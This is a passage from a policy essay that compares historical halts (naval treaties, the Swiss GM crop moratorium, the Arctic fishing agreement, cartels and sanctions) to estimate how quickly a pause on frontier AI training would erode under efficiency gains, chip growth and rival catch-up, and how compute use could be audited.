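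So for the last two years, the navies knew almost exactly when the limits would end. Britain and Japan still waited to build, though they should all have started early if unravelling had worked as it does in the three-year example. In July 1936 the First Lord of the Admiralty told the House of Commons that Britain would lay down two battleships as soon as the treaty permitted (*Naval Building*, 1936). According to *New Battleships*, the plans had taken more than eighteen months, and work on the gun mountings was apparently under way before the treaty expired. Britain laid both keels on 1 January 1937, the day after the limits ended (*Two New Battleships*, Evening Post, 1937). Japan began designing the giant battleship *Yamato* in 1934 and laid its keel in November 1937.

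The treaties, like the nuclear test halt of 1958, banned the visible act but allowed most preparation for it. That probably helped them last their full term. A battleship took several years to build, so starting a few months early would have gained a navy little and might have provoked its rivals.

Other countries started building battleships sooner. Italy laid down two in 1934, and France responded with the *Richelieu* in 1935, according to the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2019). The exceptions allowed Italy to build two ships, but each came out above 40,000 tons, over the limit of 35,000. The *Richelieu* took France over its allowance, because two smaller battleships had already used 53,000 of its 70,000 tons. Germany, which was not a party, also started building battleships again in 1935.

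Japan understated the size of several cruisers. Naval Gazing (2018) describes the Japanese cheating as extensive but still judges that the Washington treaty stopped an arms race and saved all the parties money.

The holiday lasted fifteen years, five years longer than first planned. The ageing of the fleets does not fully explain why it ended, since in 1930 the navies had been willing to let their ships grow older. By the mid-1930s, however, Japan's foreign policy had changed, following its seizure of Manchuria in 1931, and Europe was rearming.

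### Switzerland's crop moratorium, since 2005

In November 2005, 55.7% of Swiss voters backed a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops. Researchers could still run field trials. Parliament has extended the moratorium five times, most recently in 2025, and it now runs to the end of 2030. By then, its successive terms of three to five years will have added up to about twenty-five years.

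New evidence has influenced these renewals less than we would expect from the argument for end dates. Parliament granted the first extension partly to wait for the results of a national research programme on the crops. In 2012 the programme reported finding no harm to health or the environment from the modified plants themselves, but parliament still extended the moratorium.

The moratorium has cost Swiss farmers little so far. Shoppers were wary of modified food, the main farmers' union supported the halt, and few of the modified crops on the market suited small Swiss farms. The moratorium's smooth record is therefore weak evidence that repeated short terms can sustain a more demanding halt.

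Gene editing may make Switzerland's moratorium on genetically modified crops harder to enforce. Techniques such as CRISPR can alter a plant's own genes without adding any from another species, and breeders hope to use them to develop crops that need less fungicide. Swiss law treats these plants as genetically modified, so the moratorium covers them. During the debate over the fourth extension, the upper house narrowly voted to exempt them. Parliament eventually kept them under the moratorium but asked the government to design a separate approval system.

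The Swiss government published a draft law in 2025 that would let growers seek approval for edited plants without foreign genes. Opponents had already launched a popular initiative to keep strict rules for these plants. In December 2025 EU negotiators provisionally agreed to relax EU rules for many such plants, so Swiss farmers may have to compete with neighbours who can grow them. If the Swiss draft becomes law, the moratorium could stay in force until 2030 but cover fewer of the crops farmers want to plant.

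### The central Arctic Ocean, since 2021

In 2018 nine countries and the European Union agreed not to start commercial fishing in the high seas of the central Arctic, an area of about 2.8 million square kilometres. Ice had kept fishing fleets out, but it was retreating. The parties include the countries around the Arctic Ocean as well as China, Japan and South Korea, which have large long-distance fleets.

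The central Arctic Ocean fisheries agreement took effect in June 2021 for sixteen years. After that it renews automatically for five years at a time unless a party objects. The parties are running a joint research programme to find out what fish live there, and they can allow limited exploratory fishing. A party can withdraw at six months' notice. Nobody has ever fished these waters commercially, so compliance in the first years is a weak test of the agreement.

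### Renewal by default or by decision

A halt can renew by default, continuing unless somebody acts to stop it, or by decision, lapsing unless its supporters win agreement again. Default renewal should be safer where governments are busy or divided, because inaction leaves the halt in place.

| Agreement | First term | At the end of the term | Who can stop it continuing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
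| Battleship holiday | 10 years | Lapses without a new agreement | Any major party that refuses to renew | Extended once, lapsed in 1936 |
| Washington treaty's other limits | To the end of 1936 | Continue until two years after notice | Any party | Ended in 1936 after Japan's notice |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 25 years | A conference decides how to extend it | No single party | Made permanent in 1995 |
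| Swiss crop moratorium | 5 years | Lapses unless parliament extends it | A majority in either house | Extended five times, to 2030 |
| Central Arctic agreement | 16 years | Renews for 5 years | Any party | First term ends in 2037 |

The drafters of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty argued in the late 1960s over whether it should be permanent or have a fixed term, as Onderco recounts in *Networked Nonproliferation*. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted it to be permanent. Italy's delegate compared permanence to an "iron corset" that might burst, and Italy proposed a fixed term that would renew automatically, with a right to leave at six months' notice. The Soviet Union objected that this made leaving too easy. The parties agreed to hold a conference after twenty-five years, which would decide by majority whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for further fixed periods.

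By 1995 most of the doubts about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came from non-aligned countries, which thought the nuclear powers had done too little to disarm. Some proposals would have required a vote to start each new period, and others would have let the treaty continue unless a majority voted to stop it. The conference made the treaty permanent, but in return the nuclear powers had to promise to finish negotiating a test ban by 1996. The treaty's fixed term gave the other members bargaining power they would have lacked if it had been permanent from the start.

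Who can block a renewal may matter as much as the default. Suppose each of the ten parties to the Arctic agreement has a 5% chance of objecting when a term ends, independently of the others. If one objection is enough to block renewal, the chance of renewal is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If blocking it took a majority, the agreement would almost certainly continue. In practice, one party's objection might encourage others to object, or the others might talk that party out of objecting.

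The naval case suggests that making a halt continue by default protects it against neglect and deadlock but does little to stop a party determined to end it. The battleship holiday needed a new decision to continue after 1936 and the Washington treaty's other limits did not, yet both ended on the same day. In other cases, inertia has been enough to keep a halt going. The test halt continued after the one-year American pledge lapsed, and the zero quotas on whaling stayed in force when the whaling commission failed to agree on new ones after its 1990 deadline.

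A default also makes it harder to prepare for the last day, because nobody knows when it will be until a party objects. The notice period then determines how much warning the others get. Japan's rivals had two years, which was long enough to design new battleships. A party to the Arctic agreement can wait until six months before a term ends to object, and fishing companies could send existing boats north much faster than a navy could build a battleship.

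### Halts that come before the industry

The Swiss and Arctic halts both began before anyone was doing the banned work commercially in the places they covered, so governments had no laid-off workers to compensate and no fleet waiting to return. In the central Arctic, the parties also could not tell who would gain most from fishing. If Koremenos is right, this uncertainty made a limited term attractive to all of them.

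In the incentive model's worked example, compliance lasted six years when the gain from a breach started at 10. If the gain starts at 1 because no industry exists yet, and nothing else changes, compliance lasts nearly nineteen years. Starting a halt early therefore makes compliance last longer, but it can still end.

A fixed-term halt also does little to stop work elsewhere. Foreign companies and laboratories kept developing new crops while Swiss fields stayed closed to them, and gene editing entered the Swiss debate from abroad. Long-distance fishing fleets already exist and could go to the Arctic if their operators had a reason to. The parties' own research could provide that reason. If a survey found a large stock of valuable fish, the gain from leaving the agreement or blocking its renewal in 2037 would suddenly rise.

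## Is there a common pattern? Cartels, sanctions and treaties counted

A few test bans, fishing closures and naval treaties cannot show whether halts in general weaken at a predictable rate. Studies of cartels, economic sanctions and international organisations, some covering hundreds of cases, are the closest substitutes for a large sample of halts.

A *cartel* is a group of competing firms that agree to keep prices high, usually by limiting output or dividing up customers. Cartels face some of the same strains as halts, because each member could gain by secretly selling more than it promised, and outside firms can take the business that members give up. Cartels may outlast comparable halts, because restraint earns their members money every year, while a halt usually costs its parties money. But most modern cartels are illegal and have to hide, which makes them harder to run than an open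 agreement with inspectors.

### How long cartels last

Levenstein and Suslow (2010), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, studied 81 international cartels convicted in the United States or the European Union since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of seven, but their lifespans varied widely (a standard deviation of 5.8 years). Just under a tenth lasted two years or less, and a third of those that lasted more than five years also lasted more than ten.

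Going by these figures, about 5% of the cartels ended in each of the first two years, compared with about 20% of the survivors in each year between the fifth and the tenth. This rise looks like decay, but Levenstein and Suslow warn that the sample probably misses cartels that failed before any authority noticed them, which would make the risk of ending early look too low.

*The Determinants of Cartel Duration in Brazil* (Burnier da Silveira, 2025) examines all 120 cartels that Brazil's competition authority punished between 1999 and 2022. They lasted 4.1 years on average, but the median was one year. The paper also quotes survival figures that Bertrand and Lumineau calculated for 41 European cartels. Both sets of figures can be converted into an average yearly hazard, the chance that a surviving cartel ends in a given year.

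| Sample | Years 1–5 | Years 6–10 | Years 11–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 European cartels | 10% | 10% | 19% |
| 120 Brazilian cartels | 21% | 18% | 19% |

The Brazilian cartels were most likely to end in their first year, when about half of them did. The survivors then ended at a rate of about 11% a year until the fifth year. The European cartels ended at nearly double their earlier rate after the tenth year, but only about fourteen had lasted that long. Nine of those ended in the next five years, compared with the six that would have ended at the earlier rate. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten.

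Tougher enforcement could also make older cartels look weaker. For example, a cartel founded in 1985 turned ten in 1995, just as the authorities began to pursue international cartels much harder. Levenstein and Suslow found that the risk of a cartel ending for any reason rose significantly after 1995.

The recorded lengths are uncertain too. Brazilian cartels were recorded as lasting 7.7 years on average when a member had confessed in return for leniency, and 2.8 years otherwise. Burnier da Silveira suggests that confessions supply better evidence, which lets the authority trace a cartel further back. Even members can disagree about when a cartel ended. Two producers of organic peroxides told the European Commission that their cartel had ended around 1992 and a new one had begun, while a third said the same cartel had continued but worked badly for a time.

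### Studies that leave out age

The more elaborate studies mostly do not estimate the effect of age at all. Levenstein and Suslow use a method called Cox regression, which treats the hazard of a cartel with traits x at age t as

λ(t; x) = λ₀(t) × exp(βx).

Here λ₀(t) is the part of the hazard that depends on age, and β measures how much each trait raises or lowers the hazard. When a cartel ends at age six, the method compares its traits with those of the other cartels still running at that age. They all share the same λ₀(6), so it cancels out. This is a good way to find which traits raise the hazard, but it doesn't measure the effect of age.

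Harrington and Wei, in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us About the Duration*, estimate that American cartels formed between 1960 and 1985 had a 17% chance of ending each year, with a likely range of 14% to 20%. Their model lets the risk differ between cartels but assumes that each cartel's risk stays constant, so it cannot show whether cartels become more likely to end as they age.

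Harrington and Wei mainly set out to correct for selection, since researchers see only the cartels that authorities discover. If cartels differ mainly in how easily they collapse, the weak ones tend to collapse before anyone finds them, so the discovered cartels overstate how long cartels last. If they differ mainly in how easily they are discovered, the conspicuous ones end early and dominate the sample, which then understates how long cartels last. Harrington and Wei estimate that the resulting error in average length is at most about 10% to 15% in either direction. They also show that the data cannot separate collapse from discovery. Other researchers had treated a figure of about 15% a year as a cartel's chance of getting caught, when it was the chance of ending for any reason.

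*Cartels Uncovered* (Hyytinen, Steen and Toivanen, 2018) avoided much of this problem by studying Finland between 1951 and 1990, when cartels were legal and could register with the government. Their members could seldom rely on a court to enforce the agreement, so they had to police one another, much as states do under many treaties. *An Anatomy of Cartel Contracts* (Hyytinen, Steen and Toivanen, 2018) found that clauses on monitoring, fines and disputes were especially common in cartels that set quotas.

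The Finnish register recorded only some of the cartels' beginnings and endings, so the researchers used a hidden Markov model to infer from the incomplete records whether each of 193 industries had a cartel in a given year. They estimated that a cartel had an 88% chance of continuing into the next year, which implies an average life of about eight and a half years. In an alternative version of the model the chance was 94%, which implies nearly seventeen years. In both versions the chance of continuing can change with the calendar year, but not with how long the cartel has already lasted.

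### What breaks cartels up

Almost 80% of Levenstein and Suslow's cartels ended when antitrust authorities intervened, but economic pressure often lay behind the intervention. The chemical company Rhône-Poulenc, already in trouble over a vitamins cartel, confessed to fixing the price of methionine, a feed additive, but kept quiet about another cartel, in methylglucamine. The methionine cartel no longer had much effect on prices because a large producer, Monsanto, refused to join, whereas the methylglucamine cartel controlled the whole world market and was still profitable. A count of causes would list the methionine cartel as an antitrust case, although outside competition had already made it hardly worth keeping.

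About a sixth of the cartels broke up before the authorities stepped in, because of cheating or competition from outsiders. Those that outsiders brought down had lasted 6.4 years on average. The fastest change was in vitamin B6, where Chinese producers went from 3% of the world market in 1991 to 48% in 1993. The next year, the members decided to end the agreement. Cheating was the main cause in only six cases, and many other cartels tolerated some cheating for years.

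A third of the cartels had agreed in advance how to compensate members who sold less than their share, typically by making members who had sold too much buy from them. These cartels were significantly less likely to collapse without action by the authorities. Cartels that retaliated against cheats were more likely to collapse in this way, though this does not prove that retaliation caused the collapses. Levenstein and Suslow think members that retaliated often disagreed about the basic terms.

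Cartels also broke up more often when a member earned too little to cover its interest payments. A firm close to bankruptcy has little reason to protect profits it may not survive to collect. General interest rates had no clear effect in this sample, but *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, Levenstein and Suslow's larger study of more than 500 American cartels, found that breakups were more likely when real interest rates were high.

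### Weak demand or a boom?

In the 1980s, economists proposed two theories of when a cartel is most likely to break down. In Green and Porter's theory, the risk is highest when demand is weak and hard to observe. A firm that loses sales can't tell whether customers are buying less or a rival is secretly undercutting it. To deter real cheating, members have to respond to bad sales with a price war, even when nobody has cheated. The price war may be a temporary punishment that preserves the cartel, but in the records it looks like a collapse. A poorly monitored halt has a similar weakness, because a party may retaliate over a suspicious signal that turns out to be innocent.

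Rotemberg and Saloner's theory instead predicts cheating during a boom that everyone can see. Suppose that in a normal year a firm can gain 10 by undercutting its partners but would lose future cooperation worth 20, so it keeps its word. If a boom triples this year's sales, undercutting brings in 30 and the firm cheats. This result depends on the boom being brief. If the firm expects sales to stay at the new level, future cooperation is worth 60 and the firm again has reason to keep its word.

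The AI boom is closer to this second theory, because demand is strong and highly visible. Companies' temptation to break a halt would depend partly on whether they expect the boom to last. A company has a strong reason to defect if it expects the best opportunities to go to whoever moves first this year. If it expects many more good years, it has more to lose from setting off a race, provided the halt protects its share of those years.

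The evidence does not clearly favour either theory. Levenstein and Suslow review one study in which legal American export cartels failed more often in downturns that firms could foresee, and another in which rapid growth in demand made international cartels less stable. In a third study, economic volatility in either direction shortened cartels' lives. Levenstein and Suslow found no significant effect of the business cycle in their own sample, perhaps because it included nothing like the Great Depression or the Second World War. In Finland, cartels were slightly more likely to continue in both unusually good and unusually bad years.

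### Sanctions tend to work early

Sanctions provide evidence about erosion because they can stay in force long after they have lost their effect. Those that succeed usually do so in the first two years. Dizaji and van Bergeijk (2013) set out to explain this pattern in *Potential early phase success and ultimate failure of economic sanctions*. In the theoretical part of the study, they argue that a sanction hurts most at first, and that the target then finds other suppliers and customers, so it has less and less to gain by giving in.

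A study of Iran tested the idea with a statistical model in which economic and political variables affect one another over time. A fall in oil and gas income created pressure for a more democratic system, but the effect was significant only for the first two years and turned negative after six to seven years as the economy adjusted. Rivals adapt similarly to export controls.

The tendency of sanctions to succeed early is weaker evidence of adaptation than it seems. Some targets are easy to hurt and give in quickly, leaving the stubborn ones under sanctions. The success rate would therefore fall over time even if no target adapted, as with a mixture of fragile and sturdy halts. The Iranian model avoids this problem because it covers a single country, but other targets may adapt at different speeds.

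Dizaji notes that an earlier analysis found the same effect of duration in finished and continuing sanctions, which suggests that including unfinished cases doesn't distort the results. That finding doesn't account for differences between targets, however. Selection also begins before sanctions are imposed. As Early and Cilizoglu (2020) point out, a threat alone can change a target's behaviour, so the targets that give way most easily may never appear in a sample of imposed sanctions. Early and Cilizoglu add that success is exceptionally hard to define.

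A sanction's age depends on the start date chosen. In 2013 VoxEU's *Could Iranian sanctions work* concluded that sanctions could soften Iran's position only in the short run. Iran reached an interim nuclear agreement that November. This was an early success if the count starts when the European Union's oil embargo took full effect, less than a year and a half before, but a very late one if it starts with the first American sanctions, more than thirty years before.

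### Leaving international organisations

States have left international organisations 488 times since 1914, according to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations*, published through the United Nations University. They find that withdrawals are usually strategic, costly and temporary, and that states often use them to seek changes in an organisation. Threats to leave serve a similar purpose. Panke, Grundsfeld and Tverskoi (2025) count more than 120 such threats against regional organisations since 1945, and just over 50 departures.

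von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations*, doubt that withdrawals generally kill organisations. In an earlier draft, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas argued that the danger rises when a large share of the members leaves or when a key member does, and that other departures can even strengthen an organisation. The nuclear test halts fit this argument, since the Soviet Union was a key party in 1961 and North Korea never was.

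This research covers which states leave and what follows, so it doesn't estimate how the risk of exit changes with age. Exits also tend to come in groups. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from dozens of organisations and treaties, some much older than others. Counting each withdrawal as a separate failure would count one political decision dozens of times. The sample is also selected, because governments mostly join organisations they expect to stay in. *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) argues that leaving damages a state's reputation. That would keep some dissatisfied members in, so their continued membership doesn't show that they still comply.

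### No decay rate to borrow

None of these studies supports a decay rate that a planner could apply to a halt. Even the average risk varies too much between samples to be a useful forecast.

| Cartels studied | Yearly chance of ending | Standing after five years | Treatment of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, legal (Hyytinen and colleagues) | 6% or 12% | 73% or 53% | Assumed to have no effect |
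| Europe (Bertrand and Lumineau) | 10% in years 1–5 | 60% | Survival curve only |
| United States (Harrington and Wei) | 17% | 39% | Assumed to have no effect |
| Brazil (Burnier da Silveira) | 21% in years 1–5 | 31% | Survival curve only |

Depending on which of these rates is used, a halt's estimated chance of lasting five years ranges from 31% to 73%. The legal Finnish cartels outlasted the prosecuted European ones only in the alternative version of the model. They also operated in a different economy and period, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much prosecution shortens cartels' lives.

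Lifespans vary enormously in all the samples. Levenstein and Suslow's review of earlier work in *What Determines Cartel Success* (2006) found that many cartels break up within a year, many others last five to ten years, and some last for decades. We would expect this split from a mixture of fragile and sturdy agreements. Cartels and sanctions both lose force when outsiders or targets find a way around them, although vitamin producers found one within about two years and Iran's economy took six or seven.

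The studies therefore point to four risk factors: growing competition from outsiders, a member in financial trouble, disputes over the terms and, for organisations, the loss of a key member. Most of these can change quickly however old the agreement or organisation is, and a planner can watch for them directly.

Estimating a decay rate would take many more comparable halts than have occurred. Suppose a halt's chance of ending is 2% in its first year and rises by two percentage points each year. About 6% of halts would then end in the first two years, compared with 19% if the chance were a constant 10% a year. A researcher using only those early endings would need to follow roughly fifty similar halts from their first day to have a good chance of telling the two patterns apart. There have been only five nuclear test halts, and they were not very similar.

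## How fast would a halt on AI development loosen?

Past halts don't show how fast a halt on AI would loosen, but analysts already measure several of the pressures that would act on it. Each year, developers need less computation to train a model of a given ability, and they also have more chips. As a halt went on, those outside it would use the time to catch up and companies would forgo more income, but inspectors would also gain experience.

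Suppose the halt forbids any training run above a *threshold* of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Anthropic called that figure a starting point for regulation when it backed California's AI safety law, SB 53.

### Training gets cheaper

*Algorithmic efficiency* is how much ability a developer gets from a given amount of computation. It rises as researchers find better model designs, data and training methods, so a fixed computation threshold covers fewer and fewer of the models its drafters had in mind.

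Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast efficiency rises. They placed 179 models on a single scale of ability, using scores from 38 benchmarks. They then used three families of Llama models to work out how much ability a developer gains from extra computation when the methods stay the same. Their equation is

C = k × ln F + b,

where C is a model's ability, F is the number of operations in its training, k is the gain from extra computation and b is the quality of the methods. They put k at 0.168 and found that b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. The computation needed for a fixed level of ability therefore falls by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about six, every year.

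The table applies this rate to a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today. It also shows a slower rate, at which the same saving takes twice as long. The hardware figures assume that an Nvidia H100 chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and that a developer gets 40% of that for 100 days.

| Years into the halt | Operations, full rate | H100s for 100 days | Operations, half rate | H100s for 100 days |
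|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4,800 | 4.1 × 10²⁵ | 12,000 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 800 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4,800 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 130 | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | 2,000 |

The 29,000 chips needed today provide about 1% of the computing power that ChinaTalk estimates China has. After three years, a developer could match today's model with 130 to 2,000 chips while staying far below the threshold.

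These figures are very uncertain. Across the three Llama families, the estimates range from no reduction in training compute to a fiftyfold reduction each year. At the fiftyfold rate, a single H100 could train today's 10²⁶ FLOP model in under a month by the third year, which is hard to believe. Benchmark scores may also exaggerate progress, because developers tune newer models to the tests. But when Ho and colleagues looked at the models with the most efficient methods instead of the most capable models, they found a faster rate, about nine times a year.

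The rate can also change abruptly. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their abilities improved roughly two to three times as fast as those of other models. A schedule drawn up before these models appeared would probably have lowered the threshold too slowly.

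A threshold of 10²⁶ training operations would already miss many leading models. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, fell below it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, added that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face attack outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵. At the sixfold rate, that tenfold cut would offset about fifteen months of progress.

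McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so its competitors' models may still exceed 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan's statement also covers most Claude models, but not all. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that whether it was bad news depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. He guessed that Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, might have taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that this year's better methods would reduce the requirement to about 10²⁶.

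Even if everyone obeyed a cap on training compute, models would keep improving. Ho and colleagues estimate that frontier models improve by 0.55 units a year on their scale, and that better methods alone would add about 0.3 units a year with compute held fixed. By those central estimates, a cap would slow progress by a little under half. Their range for the gain from better methods is 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, so a cap could stop most of the progress or hardly any.

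### Whether a halt would slow the savings

A halt might itself slow the gains in efficiency, because researchers need chips to test new methods. *My picture of the present in AI* lists compute for experiments among the inputs to algorithmic progress, and estimates that algorithmic progress accounts for perhaps 60% to 80% of all AI progress. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though Anthropic's training runs are small.

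Some methods also work much better in large training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes experiments that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient in runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 28 times as efficient at 10¹⁷. The experimenters extrapolated to a 91-fold advantage at the scale of the original 2017 transformer. If the same is true of newer methods, a small secret project would benefit less than the table suggests, because Ho and colleagues assume the same rate of saving at every scale.

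In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) thinks this effect is real but small. He argues that AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, so growth in compute has little time to inflate the results. But he is studying whether AI could rapidly improve itself without more hardware, and his numbers are illustrative. He asks companies to publish the data that would test the claim.

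Kaplan's disclosure seems to count against the objection, since Anthropic advanced the frontier without enormous training runs, but its total compute use grew sharply over the same period. The company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Much of that presumably went on serving customers, but the rest could pay for many experiments. The gains may therefore depend on plentiful compute even if no single run is very large.

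How much a halt slows the savings probably depends on what it forbids. A cap on the size of each training run would leave most experiments legal, so the full rate seems more likely. A limit on all the compute that companies use to improve their models would take away much of what researchers need, so the half rate may be closer. Even then, researchers could keep working on theory and small experiments with help from existing models. McCandlish expects AI to take on more of the research and speed up progress even if training runs do not get much larger.

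### Chips and the overhang

The computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. The total computing power of all AI chips in existence has grown faster, by about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

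If chip production continued during a halt, it would add to the overhang of stored-up progress. The table multiplies the gains in efficiency by the growth in total capacity, which is assumed to be 2.5-fold a year.

| Length of halt | Chips alone | With efficiency at half rate | With efficiency at full rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.5 times | 6 times | 15 times |
| 2 years | 6 times | 38 times | 225 times |
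| 3 years | 16 times | 230 times | 3,400 times |

After a three-year halt, developers could therefore have the equivalent of several hundred to several thousand times today's training capacity. They couldn't use all of it immediately, because engineers would first have to make much larger training runs work with methods tested only in small ones. Without a halt, developers would use the extra capacity gradually and could study each model before training the next. After a halt, they could skip several of those intermediate models, and a company that resumed a few months before the others might gain a large advantage.

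The chips would stay in use during a halt. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla) finds that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than supply. The simplest pause proposed in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) would use this demand by requiring companies to spend all their compute on running models for customers. The companies would keep earning, much as Newfoundland's fishers got by on shrimp and crab. But unlike a fishing crew that has sold its boat, a company could quickly resume its old work by switching its chips back to training.

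Investors might also buy fewer chips if they expected no better models for several years. The hardware part of the overhang would then grow more slowly. If chip production stopped, only the efficiency gains would remain, but they would still amount to a factor of about 15 after three years at the half rate and over 200 at the full rate.

A halt that covered only the leading laboratories would leave out a lot of hardware. According to Epoch AI, other owners use much of the world's AI compute, although OpenAI's capacity has been growing about fourfold a year. As training gets cheaper, more of those owners could train a model that matches today's best.

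### How long rivals stay behind

Public estimates of how far China trails the United States in AI are rough. In June, Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months. The gap in hardware is much wider. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, about 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

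The hardware gap would protect the lead less than these figures suggest. If training a leading model takes 29,000 H100s for 100 days, China has more than enough chips to do it. But it can't run as many experiments or serve as many customers as the Americans can. American export controls therefore slow Chinese research without preventing any particular training run.

A halt could not remove some dangerous abilities that are already publicly available. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It started from security fixes that had not yet reached users and needed no human help. The researchers couldn't get it to do the same to Chrome. Anyone can download and keep an open-weight model, so a halt could prevent the release of stronger ones but could not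 recall this one.

When a leader stops, its rivals can use its published methods, steal its trained models or *distil* them by training new models on their answers. Lifland and colleagues nevertheless expect an American slowdown to slow China too, because American companies would have weaker models to distil and less worth stealing. Both effects could occur at different times, because copying helps a rival most while it is behind. The lag might shrink quickly at first, but once the rival caught up, it would have nothing left to copy and would have to rely on its own research.

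| Rivals' pace after the leader stops | Six-month lag closes after | Nine-month lag closes after |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 6 months | 9 months |
| Half | 12 months | 18 months |
| A quarter | 2 years | 3 years |

There appears to be no public measurement of how much Chinese progress depends on American models, so it is hard to choose between the rows. A quarter seems low, because Chinese companies could keep distilling existing American models until they caught up. Half is a reasonable guess if copying accounts for much of their recent progress. Their pace could rise for a time if American researchers moved to laboratories still allowed to work.

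### The money at stake

Josh You estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. In the incentive model's worked example, compliance lasted six years when the gain from a breach grew by 20% a year. If the gain tripled every year instead, compliance would last one year.

Spending is an imperfect guide to that gain, however. A company that had to stop training could still sell access to its existing models, so it would not lose all its income at once as the cod fishers did. If it broke the halt, it would gain the customers that a better model would attract. That gain might be modest while all its competitors had also stopped training, but it would become much larger once a foreign rival offered a better model.

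Companies have also bought chips and data centres expecting better models, and their lenders may not wait for a halt to end. Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels broke up more often when a member earned too little to cover its interest payments. Whichever company had borrowed most might similarly threaten a long halt on AI.

People inside the companies already feel this pressure. In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies, including Amodei, Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier (2026)*, which describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The statement asks the American government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development, which suggests that many signatories would prefer limits that also bind their competitors.

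### What monitors could learn to do

According to the same statement, the world lacked the technical and governance tools to deliberately slow the whole AI frontier. A national stop may be easier to arrange. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could already, with little setup, require its own companies to slow down, and that preparation would make such a slowdown cheaper and more effective.

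*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how auditors could check such a slowdown. Each company would log who ran each job on its chips, for how long, and with what code or data. It would sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would then verify the totals. In one example, the share of compute devoted to improving capabilities falls from 66% to 20%.

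Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version would fail against a company determined to cheat, which could rent chips elsewhere or label capabilities research as something else. They argue that further measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under heavy pressure to cheat. That is accurate enough to confirm a fall from 66% to 20%, but less useful for enforcing a complete stop. For a company with the equivalent of a million H100s, 6% is 60,000 chips, twice what the 10²⁶ training run needs today.

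Some of the monitoring has begun. Amodei reports that outside evaluators have started work inside Anthropic, with access similar to an employee's. A White House accord recommends similar steps across the industry, and the United States has agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how the company divides its compute, how much of its research AI performs, and how well people oversee its AI agents. These arrangements could improve with practice, but most are voluntary and none yet gives inspectors access to Chinese laboratories.

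Governments could also require new chips to report their location or record what they run. This would help only as these chips replaced existing ones. If total capacity grew 2.5 times a year and every new chip had such a feature, today's chips would make up 40% of the total after one year and about 6% after three. Continued chip production would therefore make monitoring easier while also adding to the overhang.

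Yet even that remaining 6% would be enough for a secret project. At the start of 2026, companies and governments owned the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, drawing over 10 gigawatts before overheads, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. That is about 0.7 kilowatts each. A 10²⁶ run today therefore draws about 20 megawatts, so inspectors could look for its power supply and cooling. In the third year, the 130 chips in the full-rate estimate would draw about 90 kilowatts and fit in an ordinary server room, while the 2,000 chips in the half-rate estimate would draw about 1.3 megawatts.

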